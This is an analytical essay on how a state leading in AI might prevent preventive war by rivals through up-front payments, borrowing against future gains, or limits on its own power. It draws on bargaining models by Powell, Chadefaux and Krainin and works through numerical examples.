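# Paying Rivals in Advance: Up-Front Transfers, Escrow, Trusts and Equity Stakes as Commitments by an AI Leader

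## Why a leader's promises to share later are hard to believe

Paying rivals in advance is a proposed way for a country that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) to keep the peace with the countries behind it. The leader is a state, together with its companies, that is ahead in AI and will probably grow stronger relative to everyone else. A rival is a state that expects to lose bargaining power as this happens. A leader has reasons to promise its rivals a share of what AI brings, such as money, medicines or access to the technology. But by the time the share is due, the leader may be so strong that no rival could make it keep its promise. An up-front payment is a concession the leader hands over before this shift in power, while its rivals can still refuse a bad deal.

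The reasoning behind such payments predates concerns about AI. It comes from political science research that treats war as a failure of bargaining, and most of it concerns ordinary armies, coups and civil wars.

### War as a failed bargain

Suppose two states want the same province, and both know that the stronger one would have a three in four chance of winning a war over it. If the weaker state handed over three quarters of the province without a fight, each state would hold about what it could expect from a war, without the losses. Because both would avoid those losses, the stronger state would settle for slightly less than three quarters, and the weaker state would give up slightly more.

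In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments ever fail to reach a deal if some deal always beats fighting. Robert Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, discusses two main answers, that governments lack information about each other or that they cannot commit to a deal.

Information problems arise because each government knows its own army better than its opponent does and has a motive to exaggerate its strength. A more generous offer makes peace more likely but gives more away, so a state's best offer often carries some risk of war. Powell doubts that this explains long conflicts, because a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, and the two sides usually know each other's strength quite well after a few years of fighting. He therefore looks to commitment problems, though he calls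 this a research "bet" and doesn't claim to have proved it. Up-front payments address commitment problems, and do little for a government that has misjudged its opponent's army.

### How a shift in power spoils the deal

A commitment problem here means that a side growing stronger cannot bind itself to terms it will later be able to reject. No court or police force can make a state keep such terms.

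Powell's model shows how this leads to war. Two sides share an income that arrives in each period. One side offers the other part of the current income, and the other accepts or fights. A war destroys the current income and some of the future income, and the winner takes the rest. The two sides can agree on how to divide the current income, but they cannot commit to how they will divide future income.

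Now suppose the side that receives the offers grows weaker over time. It has a decent chance of winning a war today and a poor chance tomorrow, so to keep the peace the rising side must give it at least as much as it would expect from a war today. The rising side can offer all of today's income, plus what the declining side could later get by fighting from a weaker position. A promise of anything more is not credible, because the rising side will have no reason to keep it. If the total is less than a war now is worth, the declining side attacks. This can happen even if neither side is mistaken or malicious. Powell expresses the condition as an inequality, in which fighting breaks out when the shift in power is larger than the surplus that peace would leave to share.

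In Powell's model, the rising side, here the AI leader, is worse off for being free to break its word. It makes all the offers, so it never has to give the declining side more than a war would. The declining side therefore expects the same amount from peace as from war, and everything that peace saves goes to the rising side. The rising side loses all of that if war comes, so it would gladly accept a way to bind itself to its promises. If the two sides bargained more evenly, they would share the loss, but the leader would still bear some of it.

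Paying early is the natural remedy, because in the model the sides can commit only to a division of the income they have now. The more the rival already has, the less it needs from promises about the future. The leader can't hand over more than it has available today, though Powell notes that loans or outside aid would ease the problem. The model also assumes that each side uses up its share as soon as it arrives, so nobody can take it back. In practice, a strong leader could freeze a rival's bank account or stop supplying the parts that keep its factory running.

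The same mechanism appears outside international politics. Powell describes work by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson on coups, in which the poor hold power and would like to buy off a rich elite. In a bad year, the government can't do so even by cutting taxes to zero. It can promise low taxes in later years, but times will probably be better then, the elite will no longer be able to threaten a coup, and the government will break the promise. So the elite stages a coup while it can. Powell also cautions that the shift in power has to be very large, and that a side that sees itself slipping can often make up some of the difference by spending more on arms, so the argument applies only where something can shift power a lot and quickly.

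### Why AI might be such a case

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that a small lead in building capable AI may grow into a much larger one. A state that alone had powerful AI might use it to design new weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks or manipulate politics abroad. At the extreme, it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and to keep doing so. The paper treats the United States as the leader and calls the use of such a lead to threaten another country's survival "trampling".

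Most of the things that normally make a promise between states believable look weak when an AI leader promises to share later. A government that breaks its word usually damages its reputation, but American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other governments can only punish a state that still needs something from them. The threat of forfeiting money may be weak too, because a sum that looks enormous today may look trivial to an economy that AI has transformed.

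The officials who make the promise may also leave office, or find dominance more attractive once it is within reach. In one of Patell and Guest's models, a rival attacks if the chance of such a change of heart is greater than the loss from fighting a war now, divided by the loss from being trampled. A rival that thinks being trampled would be ten times as bad as a war therefore attacks if the chance is above one in ten.

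Patell and Guest show that a leader cannot prove its good intentions by giving up something expensive. A leader that secretly plans to trample its rivals gains even more than an honest one from avoiding an attack in the meantime, so it would spend just as freely. In their model, the money is burnt and nobody receives it. An up-front payment is also very weak evidence of the leader's character, and if it works, it does so because the rival receives something.

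In the United States, private companies, not the government, have the strongest drive to build such systems, but rivals may not care much about the distinction. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The research found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power.

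### How likely is a preventive attack?

A preventive attack is one a state makes now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. Patell and Guest put Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of opinion on how likely such an attack is, and a group of researchers at RAND, an American research institute, at the low end. Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want great powers to keep one another's AI projects in check by threatening to attack them. Michael Mazarr (2026) responds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that mutual restraint and assurance would be a better foundation than threats of preventive war.

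RAND researchers have examined six ways AI could lead to war, including preventive war, and think none is likely to cause a major one. According to RAND's summary of their 2025 article, leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, and nuclear weapons still discourage aggression. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also judge war unlikely. They add that a state is relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) than to stop someone else from getting one. If they are right, much of the remaining danger comes from the leader, and paying the rival does not obviously reduce that danger.

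Fearon's own chapter on AI, in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doubts that military power will shift nearly as much as people fear. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that it could never rehearse. Its opponent could respond with decoys or smuggle bombs in. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population about 7 percent the size of that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed rival has less to lose from the leader's rise, and the leader would need to pay it less. The argument does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from them.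 Those countries are also poorly placed to attack the leader over its rise.

Fearon's case seems strong to me as an account of what AI can do to a well-prepared nuclear power.

But a government acts on what it believes, and Karl Mueller, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that beliefs about AGI will matter more for stability than the facts. Patell and Guest similarly argue that rivals may fear a decisive strategic advantage enough to act, even if it is impossible. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that desperation drove into a disastrous war. He also thinks Chinese leaders might feel no such pressure, because they might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then make better use of it themselves.

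Deliberate war between nuclear powers looks unlikely on this evidence. Sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations are harder to rule out because they are cheaper and easier to deny. A small attack can also grow into a large conflict.

The uncertainty also helps the leader. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will get one, or that the leader would abuse it. Patell and Guest conclude that the leader may then only need to reduce the rival's fear enough to prevent an attack. A payment well short of covering the worst case could be enough.

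### What rivals can see

Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro instead object to the theory itself. As Matthew Kocher explains in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, they argue that power rarely shifts fast enough to cause a war unless a government decides to make it shift. The Japanese and German economies rose quickly relative to the American one in the 1980s, but neither country built a powerful military, and the United States never treated them as security threats.

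A government that decides to arm must wait years for the weapons. If a stronger opponent can see the programme, it can strike before the weapons are ready, and a government that knows this will not start. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about whether the other side is arming. The main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the Bush administration believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme, although he had none.

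The threats that Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend rest on similar logic, but it applies less well to AI than to Iraq. Iraq was far weaker than the United States, whereas the AI leader is likely to be one of the world's strongest states, so a rival's threat to bomb its data centres is harder to believe. Companies also build AI for profit, so power may shift without any government having chosen it. Rivals can see data centres from outside, but Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that outside signs alone are unlikely to show whether computing power serves civilian or military purposes. Debs and Monteiro blame this kind of uncertainty for preventive wars. Payments would not remove it, so a leader that pays would probably also have to let its rivals see some of what it is doing.

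### What else a payment could buy

Besides peace, a leader might want rivals to agree to safety and security standards for AI. Brundage wants countries to agree on such standards and to check that others keep them. Most of the incentives he lists are penalties, such as cutting off advanced chips, tariffs and, in extreme cases, military threats, but he also suggests rewards, including early access to the commercial benefits of AI. If the leader pays for an agreement up front, a rival could take the money and then ignore the agreement. Mueller observes that rewards tend to work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour, which is a reason for the leader to hold some of the money back. But a rival that doubts the leader's promises will want the money early.

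A leader might also pay a rival not to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. One country gets AGI first and collects a larger prize, while the other still gains something as the technology spreads. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of haste, both countries tend to speed up, even when both would be better off slowing down together.

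The model does not include payments, but it can be used to infer which ones would help. An unconditional payment would not change the rival's choice, because the rival could keep the money and race anyway. To slow the rival down, the leader would have to pay only if the rival held back, or make coming second more rewarding. A reward for coming second is due after somebody has won, when the winner is strong enough to refuse to pay.

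## How large an up-front payment has to be

An up-front payment has to make peace worth at least as much to the rival as an attack today. The leader can supply some of that value from its current income and some through promises that the rival has reason to believe, but it has to find any shortfall elsewhere. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) derives a condition for war that can be used to calculate the shortfall.

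### Powell's condition

The income that the two sides divide each year in Powell's model stands for whatever they dispute and could take from each other by force or pressure, such as territory, influence over smaller countries, or control of a market or technology. It does not stand for national income.

Set this income at 1 a year. Income next year is worth a little less than income now, so each side multiplies it by a discount factor, δ, slightly below 1. The whole stream of income, starting today, is then worth B = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

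A war destroys part of every year's income and leaves the rest to the winner, so each side's expected income from a war is its chance of winning multiplied by the income that remains. Let W be the rival's expected income from a war this year and L the leader's. Let L′ be the leader's expected income from a war next year, when the leader will be stronger.

The leader can hand over this year's entire income, which is worth 1. From next year on, a stream worth B remains to be divided. By then the leader could get L′ by fighting, so nobody should believe a promise that leaves it with less than L′. The rival can therefore count on B − L′ at most, which is worth δ(B − L′) today. The best credible offer is

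1 + δ(B − L′)

and the rival attacks if W is larger. Because B equals 1 + δB, the condition for an attack can also take this form:

δL′ − L > B − (L + W)

The left side is how much the leader's power grows in a year, measured by how much more it could gain by fighting. The right side is what the leader and its rival save by staying at peace. The shortfall is the left side minus the right.

### A worked example

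In a hypothetical example, the income is 1 a year and the discount factor is 0.95, so the whole stream is worth 20. A war destroys 10 percent of that, leaving 18. The leader would have a 0.3 chance of winning a war this year and 0.8 from next year on.

The rival has a 0.7 chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 18 = 12.6 to it. Next year the leader could expect 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 from a war, so it can credibly promise the rival at most 20 − 14.4 = 5.6, which is worth 5.32 today. Adding this year's income brings the best credible offer to 6.32, leaving a shortfall of 12.6 − 6.32 = 6.28. To cover it, the leader would have to pay more than six years of the entire disputed income up front. If that income were $100 billion a year, the payment would be $628 billion.

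The leader would gain by paying. The rival needs 12.6 of the 20, which would leave the leader with 7.40, compared with the 5.40 it expects from a war. The difference of 2 equals what the war would have destroyed. The leader's share from next year on is worth 13.68 today, more than twice the shortfall, but the leader doesn't have that money yet, which is why borrowing matters so much to the proposal.

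6.32 is an upper limit, because it assumes that the leader will keep only what it could take by force and leave the rival everything that peace saves. The rival might expect the leader to bargain harder. If the rival expects to get only what it could win by fighting next year, which is 0.2 × 18 = 3.6, the offer is worth 4.42 and the shortfall grows to 8.18.

The result is sensitive to the other assumptions too. The table changes one number at a time.

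| Change to the example | Rival's value from fighting now | Best credible offer | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.60 | 6.32 | 6.28 |
| Leader's chance today is 0.5, not 0.3 | 9.00 | 6.32 | 2.68 |
| Leader's chance next year is 0.6, not 0.8 | 12.60 | 9.74 | 2.86 |
| War destroys 20 percent, not 10 | 11.20 | 7.84 | 3.36 |

An AI leader that is already a strong military power looks more like the second row than the first. If its chance of winning rose only from 0.3 to about 0.43, it would not need to pay anything, because the savings from peace would cover the shift. Each additional 10 percentage points would add 1.71 to the required payment.

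Krainin (2015) shows that slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay. Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises by 0.1 a year, from 0.3 now to 0.8 in five years. Looking only one year ahead, the leader's best credible offer appears to be 13.16, more than the 12.6 the rival expects from fighting now. But the leader could not keep that promise, because next year it would again have only one year's income to hand over while its power was still growing. Even if the rival took the whole income for five years, and after that the most the leader could credibly leave it, the total would be worth only 8.86. That is 3.74 too little, though the shortfall is smaller than when power shifts suddenly.

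The leader would also have to hold some of the money back, because a rival that received the whole 3.74 this year could keep it and attack next year, when it would still have a 0.6 chance of winning. In the sudden case, one payment is enough, because a year later the rival's chance has fallen to 0.2 and attacking is no longer worthwhile.

### Disagreement about the numbers

In the calculation, both sides know and agree on all the numbers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore judge the balance of power differently, and both might think they would probably win a war. In the example, a leader that put its chance of winning today at 0.5 would think a deal worth 9 to the rival was enough,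 but a rival that put the leader's chance at 0.3 would not accept less than 12.6.

Rendall and his co-authors also report warnings that AI could favour attackers over defenders. Powell's condition covers this case because a state that decides not to strike first gives its opponent the chance to do so, which also shifts power. In the example, every 5 percentage points the rival gains by striking first add 0.9 to the value of attacking today.

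An AI leader that is strong for just a few years could win a war in that time and keep what it took. Espionage, which some analysts expect to erase any AI lead quickly, would therefore reduce the required up-front payment only if it ended the lead before the leader could use it.

The expense of staying armed also makes peace less valuable. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. If peace in the example required spending a tenth of the income on weapons every year, and a decisive war would end that spending, peace would be worth 18, the same as war. The leader would then gain nothing by paying for peace.

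### If AI makes the income grow

So far, income has stayed the same while power shifted, but the reason to expect a large shift is that AI may also create great wealth. Suppose the disputed income is 1 this year and 5 in every later year. At the same discount factor, the whole stream is worth 96 today, and the stream starting next year will be worth 100 when it begins. The chances of winning and the damage from war are as before, and the numbers are again only illustrative.

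From next year on, the leader could get 0.8 × 90 = 72 by fighting, so it can credibly leave the rival 28. That is worth 26.6 today, which raises the best credible offer to 27.6. Whether that is enough depends on what happens to the growth if the rival attacks now.

If whoever wins a war today keeps the growth, the rival can expect 0.7 × 86.4, or about 60.5, from fighting. The shortfall is then about 32.9, or nearly 33 times this year's income. The leader would still gain by paying, ending with about 35.5 instead of the 25.9 it expects from a war. Future wealth therefore makes the payment larger, because the rival can try to seize that wealth too.

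If war destroys the growth, fighting is worth 12.6, as in the original example. The credible offer of 27.6 is more than twice that, so the leader does not need to pay anything up front. The rival would stay peaceful even if it received nothing this year. Because there would be much more to win next year, its 0.2 chance of winning a war then would be worth 18 at that time and 17.1 today, which is still more than 12.6.

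Most wars would probably fall in between and delay the growth. If a war today put the growth off by ten years, fighting would be worth about 41.3 to the rival and the shortfall would be about 13.7. The shortfall would disappear only if the delay lasted more than two decades. A war could burn down data centres and chip factories, but the knowledge of how to rebuild them would probably survive, so a delay that long is hard to count on.

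The required payment also depends on the kind of attack. In the calculation, a rival that wins gets everything. But sabotaging the leader's computers only slows the leader down, so the rival gets the growth only if it can produce it itself. A country with a strong AI industry therefore has more to gain from sabotage than one without, and would need a larger payment not to attempt it.

### Compensation is not reassurance

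In all of these calculations, the payment works as compensation, by making peace more valuable to the rival. A leader might also hope that a generous payment would reassure the rival that the leader means no harm. Patell and Guest argue that no sunk cost, meaning one that the leader pays whatever it does later, can provide this reassurance. A simple numerical example shows why.

Suppose a war would cost the leader 1, and trampling the rival would be worth 5 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would spend up to 1 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would spend up to 6, because avoiding the war saves it 1 and lets it trample the rival for a gain of 5. An aggressive leader would therefore spend any sum that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from the spending. The same is true for other numbers, because the aggressive leader's limit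 is always higher by whatever it would gain from trampling.

Patell and Guest find the same for costs that the leader must pay later in instalments however it behaves. Sunk costs still reveal nothing in a version where an aggressive leader fears that the rival might catch up if a decisive advantage goes unused. But a cost that the leader bears only if it breaks its word, such as a forfeited bond, can restrain even an aggressive leader, provided that the cost is at least as large as the gain from trampling.

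They do suggest one benefit of sunk costs. Voters might be angrier with a government that had spent a fortune on a promise and then broken it than with one that had only broken the promise. But they doubt that voters would punish a government much for breaking the promise at all, so the benefit would be small.

A rival that thinks the leader is aggressive may still accept a payment if the money is worth more to it than the war it gives up. The size of the shortfall depends on what the rival fears losing. In the original example, the rival keeps a 0.2 chance of winning after the shift, which gives it some bargaining power. If the leader were certain to win from next year on, the shortfall would be 9.70 instead of 6.28. If the leader could also win without any damage, no promise about later years would be credible and the shortfall would be 11.60.

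Even in these extreme cases the required payment is finite, but only because the model counts nothing except income. A government that expects the leader to overthrow it does not expect to be there to spend the money, so no sum is enough. It needs a lower chance of destruction, which a larger payment doesn't provide, because money already received gives the leader no reason to hold back.

Rendall and colleagues warn that in a race to build AI far more capable than people, humanity could lose control of it altogether. A rival that believes this has reason to fear even an honest leader. Paying the rival would not reduce that danger unless the leader also agreed to slow down or build more carefully.

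### Giving up power instead of money

If a large increase in power is the problem, the leader could agree to a smaller one. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why rising states don't do this more often and builds a model in which they can. Two states bargain over a territory that both value and over military resources that matter only because they affect who would win a war. In each of two periods, one state proposes how to divide the territory and the resources, and the other accepts or fights.

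In this model, war never happens, however large or fast the expected shift in power. The rising state gives up enough of its resources now that it will have no reason to demand more later. Because this changes what it will be able to do, other states do not have to trust it.

In the original example, the leader could avoid the payment of 6.28 by letting its chance of winning rise only to 0.43 instead of 0.8. It would end with 7.40, the same as if it had paid, because the rival must receive 12.6 either way and the leader keeps the rest. Limiting the rise would mean the leader did not have to raise money in advance. It would also leave the rival with a strong bargaining position in later years, when promises on paper might be worth little. That position might also ease the rival's fear of being destroyed, which money cannot do.

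Chadefaux gives historical examples of states bargaining in this way:

- In the 18th century, the French minister Choiseul held the navy to two thirds of the size of Britain's, to avoid provoking a British attack.
- In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their fleets. By Chadefaux's count, the agreement led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The United States had been building a fleet that was meant to be "second to none".
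- The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 put the French and German coal and steel industries under a common authority that could inspect them and impose fines. Germany's economy could keep growing, but France would have early warning if Germany started to rearm.

A less admirable case is the first partition of Poland in 1772, which kept the peace between Russia and Austria at Poland's expense. Russia's victories over Turkey had alarmed Austria, and Russia made up for the change in the balance of power by letting Austria take Polish land.

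Chadefaux argues that such bargains are more common than they look, because states often hold back quietly before a crisis begins. That is plausible but hard to test, because a state that never arms may have been avoiding a war or may never have wanted the weapons.

War can still happen when states bargain over power, and several of the reasons Chadefaux gives apply especially to AI. One is that power doesn't always come in small units. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, so the rising state may be able to offer only too little or too much. Kocher's example is Iran, which is not gaining economically on the United States but would be secure from American invasion if it had a nuclear weapon. AI systems might also reach some military abilities in a sudden jump. In Powell's example, where war destroys a tenth of the income and both sides are very patient, a jump has to raise one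 side's chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points to make war certain.

Another difficulty is that the same thing can bring both wealth and power. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. An AI leader would be in a similar position, because the computers and models that frighten the rival also produce the leader's income. Unlike scrapping battleships, holding back AI may mean giving up medicines and economic growth.

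When wealth and power overlap like this, peace can also fail because one side is less patient than the other. A rising state that cares little about the future will not make a large enough sacrifice now to satisfy a declining state that cares a lot about it. Chadefaux cautiously suggests that democracies may be less patient than autocracies, so the most dangerous pair would be a rising democracy and a declining autocracy. This is difficult to check because nobody can observe a government's patience directly.

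A leader that weakens itself to satisfy one rival is also weaker against all the others, and in a three-country version of the model this added weakness can make war the better choice. Paying in cash has less of this drawback.

Domestic politics can also undermine an agreement. In 1930 an assassin attacked the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a naval agreement that the army and many right-wing politicians regarded as treason. A later government may also abandon the agreement. Ships take years to rebuild, which gives the other side time to respond, but an AI leader that had agreed to use less computing power might be able to break its agreement much faster.

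### Buying acceptance of an alliance

A new military alliance can shift power as much as a new weapon, and its opponents usually see it coming, yet alliances rarely provoke preventive wars. *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (Benson and Smith 2021) explains this partly by payments made in advance. In its model, two countries try to form an alliance against a third, with a fixed probability of success each year. Until the alliance forms, the two countries can offer their opponent generous terms, which it can accept or respond to by attacking. Once the alliance forms, the allies are stronger and the opponent's terms get worse.

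The opponent accepts if the generous terms make up for the loss it expects later. Whether the allies can offer such terms depends on how much power will shift and how soon. Suppose the jump from 0.3 to 0.8 in the example has some chance of happening each year, instead of being certain next year. By Benson and Smith's formula, concessions out of current income keep the peace only if that chance is below about 4 percent a year, which corresponds to an average wait of about 23 years. A jump half as large would raise the limit to about 9 percent. Forecasts of rapid AI progress imply a much faster shift. If a rival believed them, a leader would be unlikely to keep the peace out of current income alone.

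Above the limit, the risk of war falls again as the alliance becomes quicker to form, because the opponent attacks only if it gets the chance before the alliance is in place. If the alliance has a 10 percent chance of forming each year, war follows nine times out of ten, and if it has a 90 percent chance, only once in ten. This gives the allies a reason to hurry or to act in secret, as France and Russia did before their alliance of 1894. An AI leader might likewise rush ahead instead of paying, which would be dangerous because it gives a worried rival a reason to strike early. Benson and Smith find that the allies are often better off accepting a weaker or slower alliance that their opponent will tolerate.

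Their main example is German reunification in 1990, when the Soviet Union still had about 400,000 troops in East Germany and opposed a united Germany in NATO. The Western governments gave the Soviet troops more time to leave and agreed to limits on NATO forces in the east. Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to keep the German army to 370,000 soldiers, and Germany lent the Soviet Union large sums. Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, agreed. The deal combined money with limits on power, and Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the limits were essential to reaching it.

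Benson and Smith contrast this with Georgia. In April 2008 NATO declared that Georgia would become a member and promised to return to the question in December, but Russia and Georgia were at war by August. Benson and Smith chose the two cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it. Georgia's conflict with its separatist regions also began long before the NATO decision.

The German case also shows how little such a payment may cover. The concessions of 1990 won Soviet acceptance of a united Germany in NATO, but in 1999 the alliance admitted Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic over Russian objections.

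## Borrowing against future gains to pay now

The leader in the worked example is 6.28 short this year because its gains come later. A house buyer with a good salary and few savings is in much the same position, and a bank will usually lend against the salary. *War with Sovereign Debt*, by Krainin, Ramsay and Wang, models a rising state that borrows in the same way. It sells bonds to investors, gives the money to its rival, and repays the investors out of what its new strength brings in.

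Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, review formal models and show that two fully informed states will avoid war if they can pay each other any amount, even if neither can commit to anything beyond today. War becomes possible when payments can come only from current output. In one of their examples, a poor country must attack a rich one now or lose its chance. The rich country's land and skilled workers will be productive for decades, but it can't hand them over in peacetime, and one year's output may not be enough to buy peace. Baliga and Sjöström explain that banks would not lend it the difference, because nobody can force a sovereign state to keep its promises, whether to a bank or to its neighbour.

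Krainin and his co-authors are more hopeful about lenders, because a state that defaults may find it hard to borrow again for any purpose. That gives it a reason to repay lenders that doesn't apply to paying its rival. In their illustration, income is 1 a year, the discount factor is 0.95, and a war costs each side half a year's income. If the rising state will have an even chance of winning after the shift, it could then expect 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 = 9.5 from a war, or about nine years of income at today's value. If it could borrow against all of that, it could offer about ten times this year's income.

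### The smallest loan that prevents a war

The model has two periods, and the second stands for the entire future. The rising state first decides how much to borrow. Its rival then proposes a division of the first period's income, and the rising state accepts or fights. The rising state's chance of winning a war then either increases, with a known probability, or stays the same. The two sides bargain again, and the loan falls due.

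In this model the declining state makes the offers, whereas in Powell's the rising state does. Once the rising state is strong, it therefore receives exactly what it could win by fighting, and it can pledge only that amount to lenders.

Let s be the rising state's chance of winning today, s′ its chance if the shift happens, p the probability of the shift, c each side's cost of war and δ the discount factor. The smallest loan that keeps the peace is

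δp(s′ − s)/(1 − δ) − s − (1 + δ)c

The first term is what the rival expects to lose from the shift. The rising state can cover part of that loss by giving up its share of this year's income, which is worth s. The last term is the saving from avoiding a war. If the expression is negative, the rising state doesn't need to borrow.

Lenders set the next limit. They want the best return and could earn a safe interest rate, r, elsewhere. If the shift does not happen, a heavily indebted state cannot repay, and the model assumes that its lenders then get nothing. To break even, they must charge (1 + r)/p per unit lent, where p is the probability that the shift happens. They refuse to lend if the resulting debt exceeds what the state could win by fighting after its rise, discounted to today.

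The rising state also has a maximum interest rate it will accept, above which it would do better to fight now than to spend its later gains on repayment.

### Unlikely but extreme shifts

Two shifts can be equally large on average but require very different debts. Suppose a war costs each side 0.5, the interest rate is 6 percent, and the rising state starts with a 0.1 chance of winning. In one case, its chance will certainly rise to 0.26. In the other, there is a 20 percent chance that it will jump to 0.9. The average rise is 0.16 in both cases, so the rival expects the same loss, and the loan needed is also the same, at 3.04 − 0.1 − 0.975 = 1.965.

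The state would owe 2.08 next year in the first case. In the second, lenders collect only one time in five, so they must ask for five times as much, or 10.41. The loan still goes ahead, because a state with a 0.9 chance of winning could pay up to 16.63. In both cases the rising state prefers borrowing to war, because it can expect about 2.5 after repaying its lenders, compared with 1.5 from fighting now.

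Lenders refuse only under tighter assumptions. The second pair of cases in the table assumes a war cost of 0.05 and a starting strength of 0.03.

| Shift in the chance of winning | Loan needed | Debt owed | Most the state could repay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.26, certain | 1.97 | 2.08 | 4.47 | Peace |
| 0.1 to 0.9, 20 percent chance | 1.97 | 10.41 | 16.63 | Peace |
| 0.03 to 0.53, certain | 9.37 | 9.93 | 10.02 | Peace |
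| 0.03 to about 0.86, 60 percent chance | 9.37 | 16.56 | 16.36 | War |

In the last case, war happens only because no lender can expect to break even. The rising state would still like to borrow, and its rival would accept the money.

Krainin and colleagues conclude that, among shifts in power of the same average size, unlikely and extreme ones are the most dangerous. Their example is a nuclear weapons programme, which is unlikely to succeed in any given year but would have a very large effect if it did. A decisive strategic advantage from AI would fit this description.

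The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that lenders lose everything when the shift fails. Krainin and colleagues think partial repayment would not fundamentally change their results. But by their own formulas, a lender that could recover whatever the state was able to pay after a failed shift would lend as readily in the last case as in the one above it. Shareholders would not face a default, because shares carry no fixed repayment.

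The later published version, *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (Krainin, Ramsay and colleagues, 2022), adds a statistical test on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992. The test provides evidence for another prediction of the model, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. The result about unlikely and extreme shifts is supported only by the theory.

### Borrowing the 6.28

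The leader in the running example looks like a good credit risk. It would owe 6.28 × 1.06 = 6.66 next year, when it could expect 14.4 from a war. After repayment it would have 7.36 at today's value, compared with 5.40 if it fought now.

This is too optimistic, because the model treats the whole future as one period in which the leader can repay its debt in a single payment. The leader's 14.4 is equivalent to an income of 0.72 a year. At 6 percent interest, it would have to give its lenders all of that income for nearly 13 years. Borrowing would still be better than war at that rate, but not at rates above about 9 percent.

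Interest rates therefore matter a great deal, and events far from the dispute can move them. Krainin and colleagues point to the years around 1929, when American lending to Europe fell from $598 million to $142 million in a single year. Germany had been relying on American loans to pay its war reparations. A war elsewhere or a surge of borrowing by other states trying to buy peace can also raise interest rates. Borrowing to pay for AI data centres might do the same.

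Lenders must also believe that the shift will happen. Suppose the rival is certain that the leader's chance of winning will reach 0.8, while lenders see only a 40 percent chance of that and expect to lose everything otherwise. They would have to ask for 16.64 in repayment, but the leader could pay at most 13.68, so they would refuse. They would lend only if they thought the probability was at least about 49 percent. This is awkward for the leader, which has to convince lenders that AI will make it dominant while telling its rival not to worry.

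### Money from inside the contest

The model's outside investors have no army or territory at stake, and no state in the dispute can attack them. Most governments with enough money to lend are not in that position. *International Lending in War and Peace* (Horn, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2024) covers 1.1 million cross-border loans, grants and guarantees by governments, central banks and international organisations since 1790. This official money often exceeded all private flows, especially during wars and financial crises.

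An ally that feared being drawn into a war might lend more generously than any bond trader would, but Krainin and colleagues show that loans between the contending states, which they call inside money, cannot always prevent preventive war. They model a network of states in which a war between any two could eventually reach all the others.

One reason the leader may be unable to borrow from a neighbour is that it would be promising repayment to a weaker state that it will later be able to defeat. If it cannot bind itself to share its gains with its rival, it cannot bind itself to repay the neighbour either. The threat of losing access to credit doesn't make the promise credible, because in this version of the model all the money belongs to states already in the contest.

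The other reason is that loans only move the contested resources around. In the model, every state's military strength rises and falls unpredictably. A patient state can wait until it is strong and then expect more than an equal share of everything by fighting. Every state can do this, but they can't all get more than an equal share. If states care enough about the future, war therefore breaks out eventually, and in the end a single state remains. A loan could still help two states through one crisis.

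Krainin and colleagues allow one exception, for countries that want peace for other reasons, such as humanitarian concern or cultural ties. How much such a country would lend depends on how much it cares, and the model puts no limit on that.

It is hard to find a lender outside the contest over AI, because a leader with a decisive strategic advantage would have power over neutral countries and their investment funds too. Private investors come closest to being outside it. A pension fund in Norway or Canada does not plan its purchases around the balance of power, and it may buy a bond just because the return is good. But the leader could refuse to pay the fund as easily as it could refuse to pay a government.

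### Would a dominant leader repay?

Krainin and colleagues assume that the rising state always repays its loans if it can. They suggest it might do so because it will want to borrow again, either for ordinary purposes or to pay off rivals during later shifts in power. Both reasons are weakest for a leader with a decisive advantage, which may be too rich to need loans and would have no rival left to pay off.

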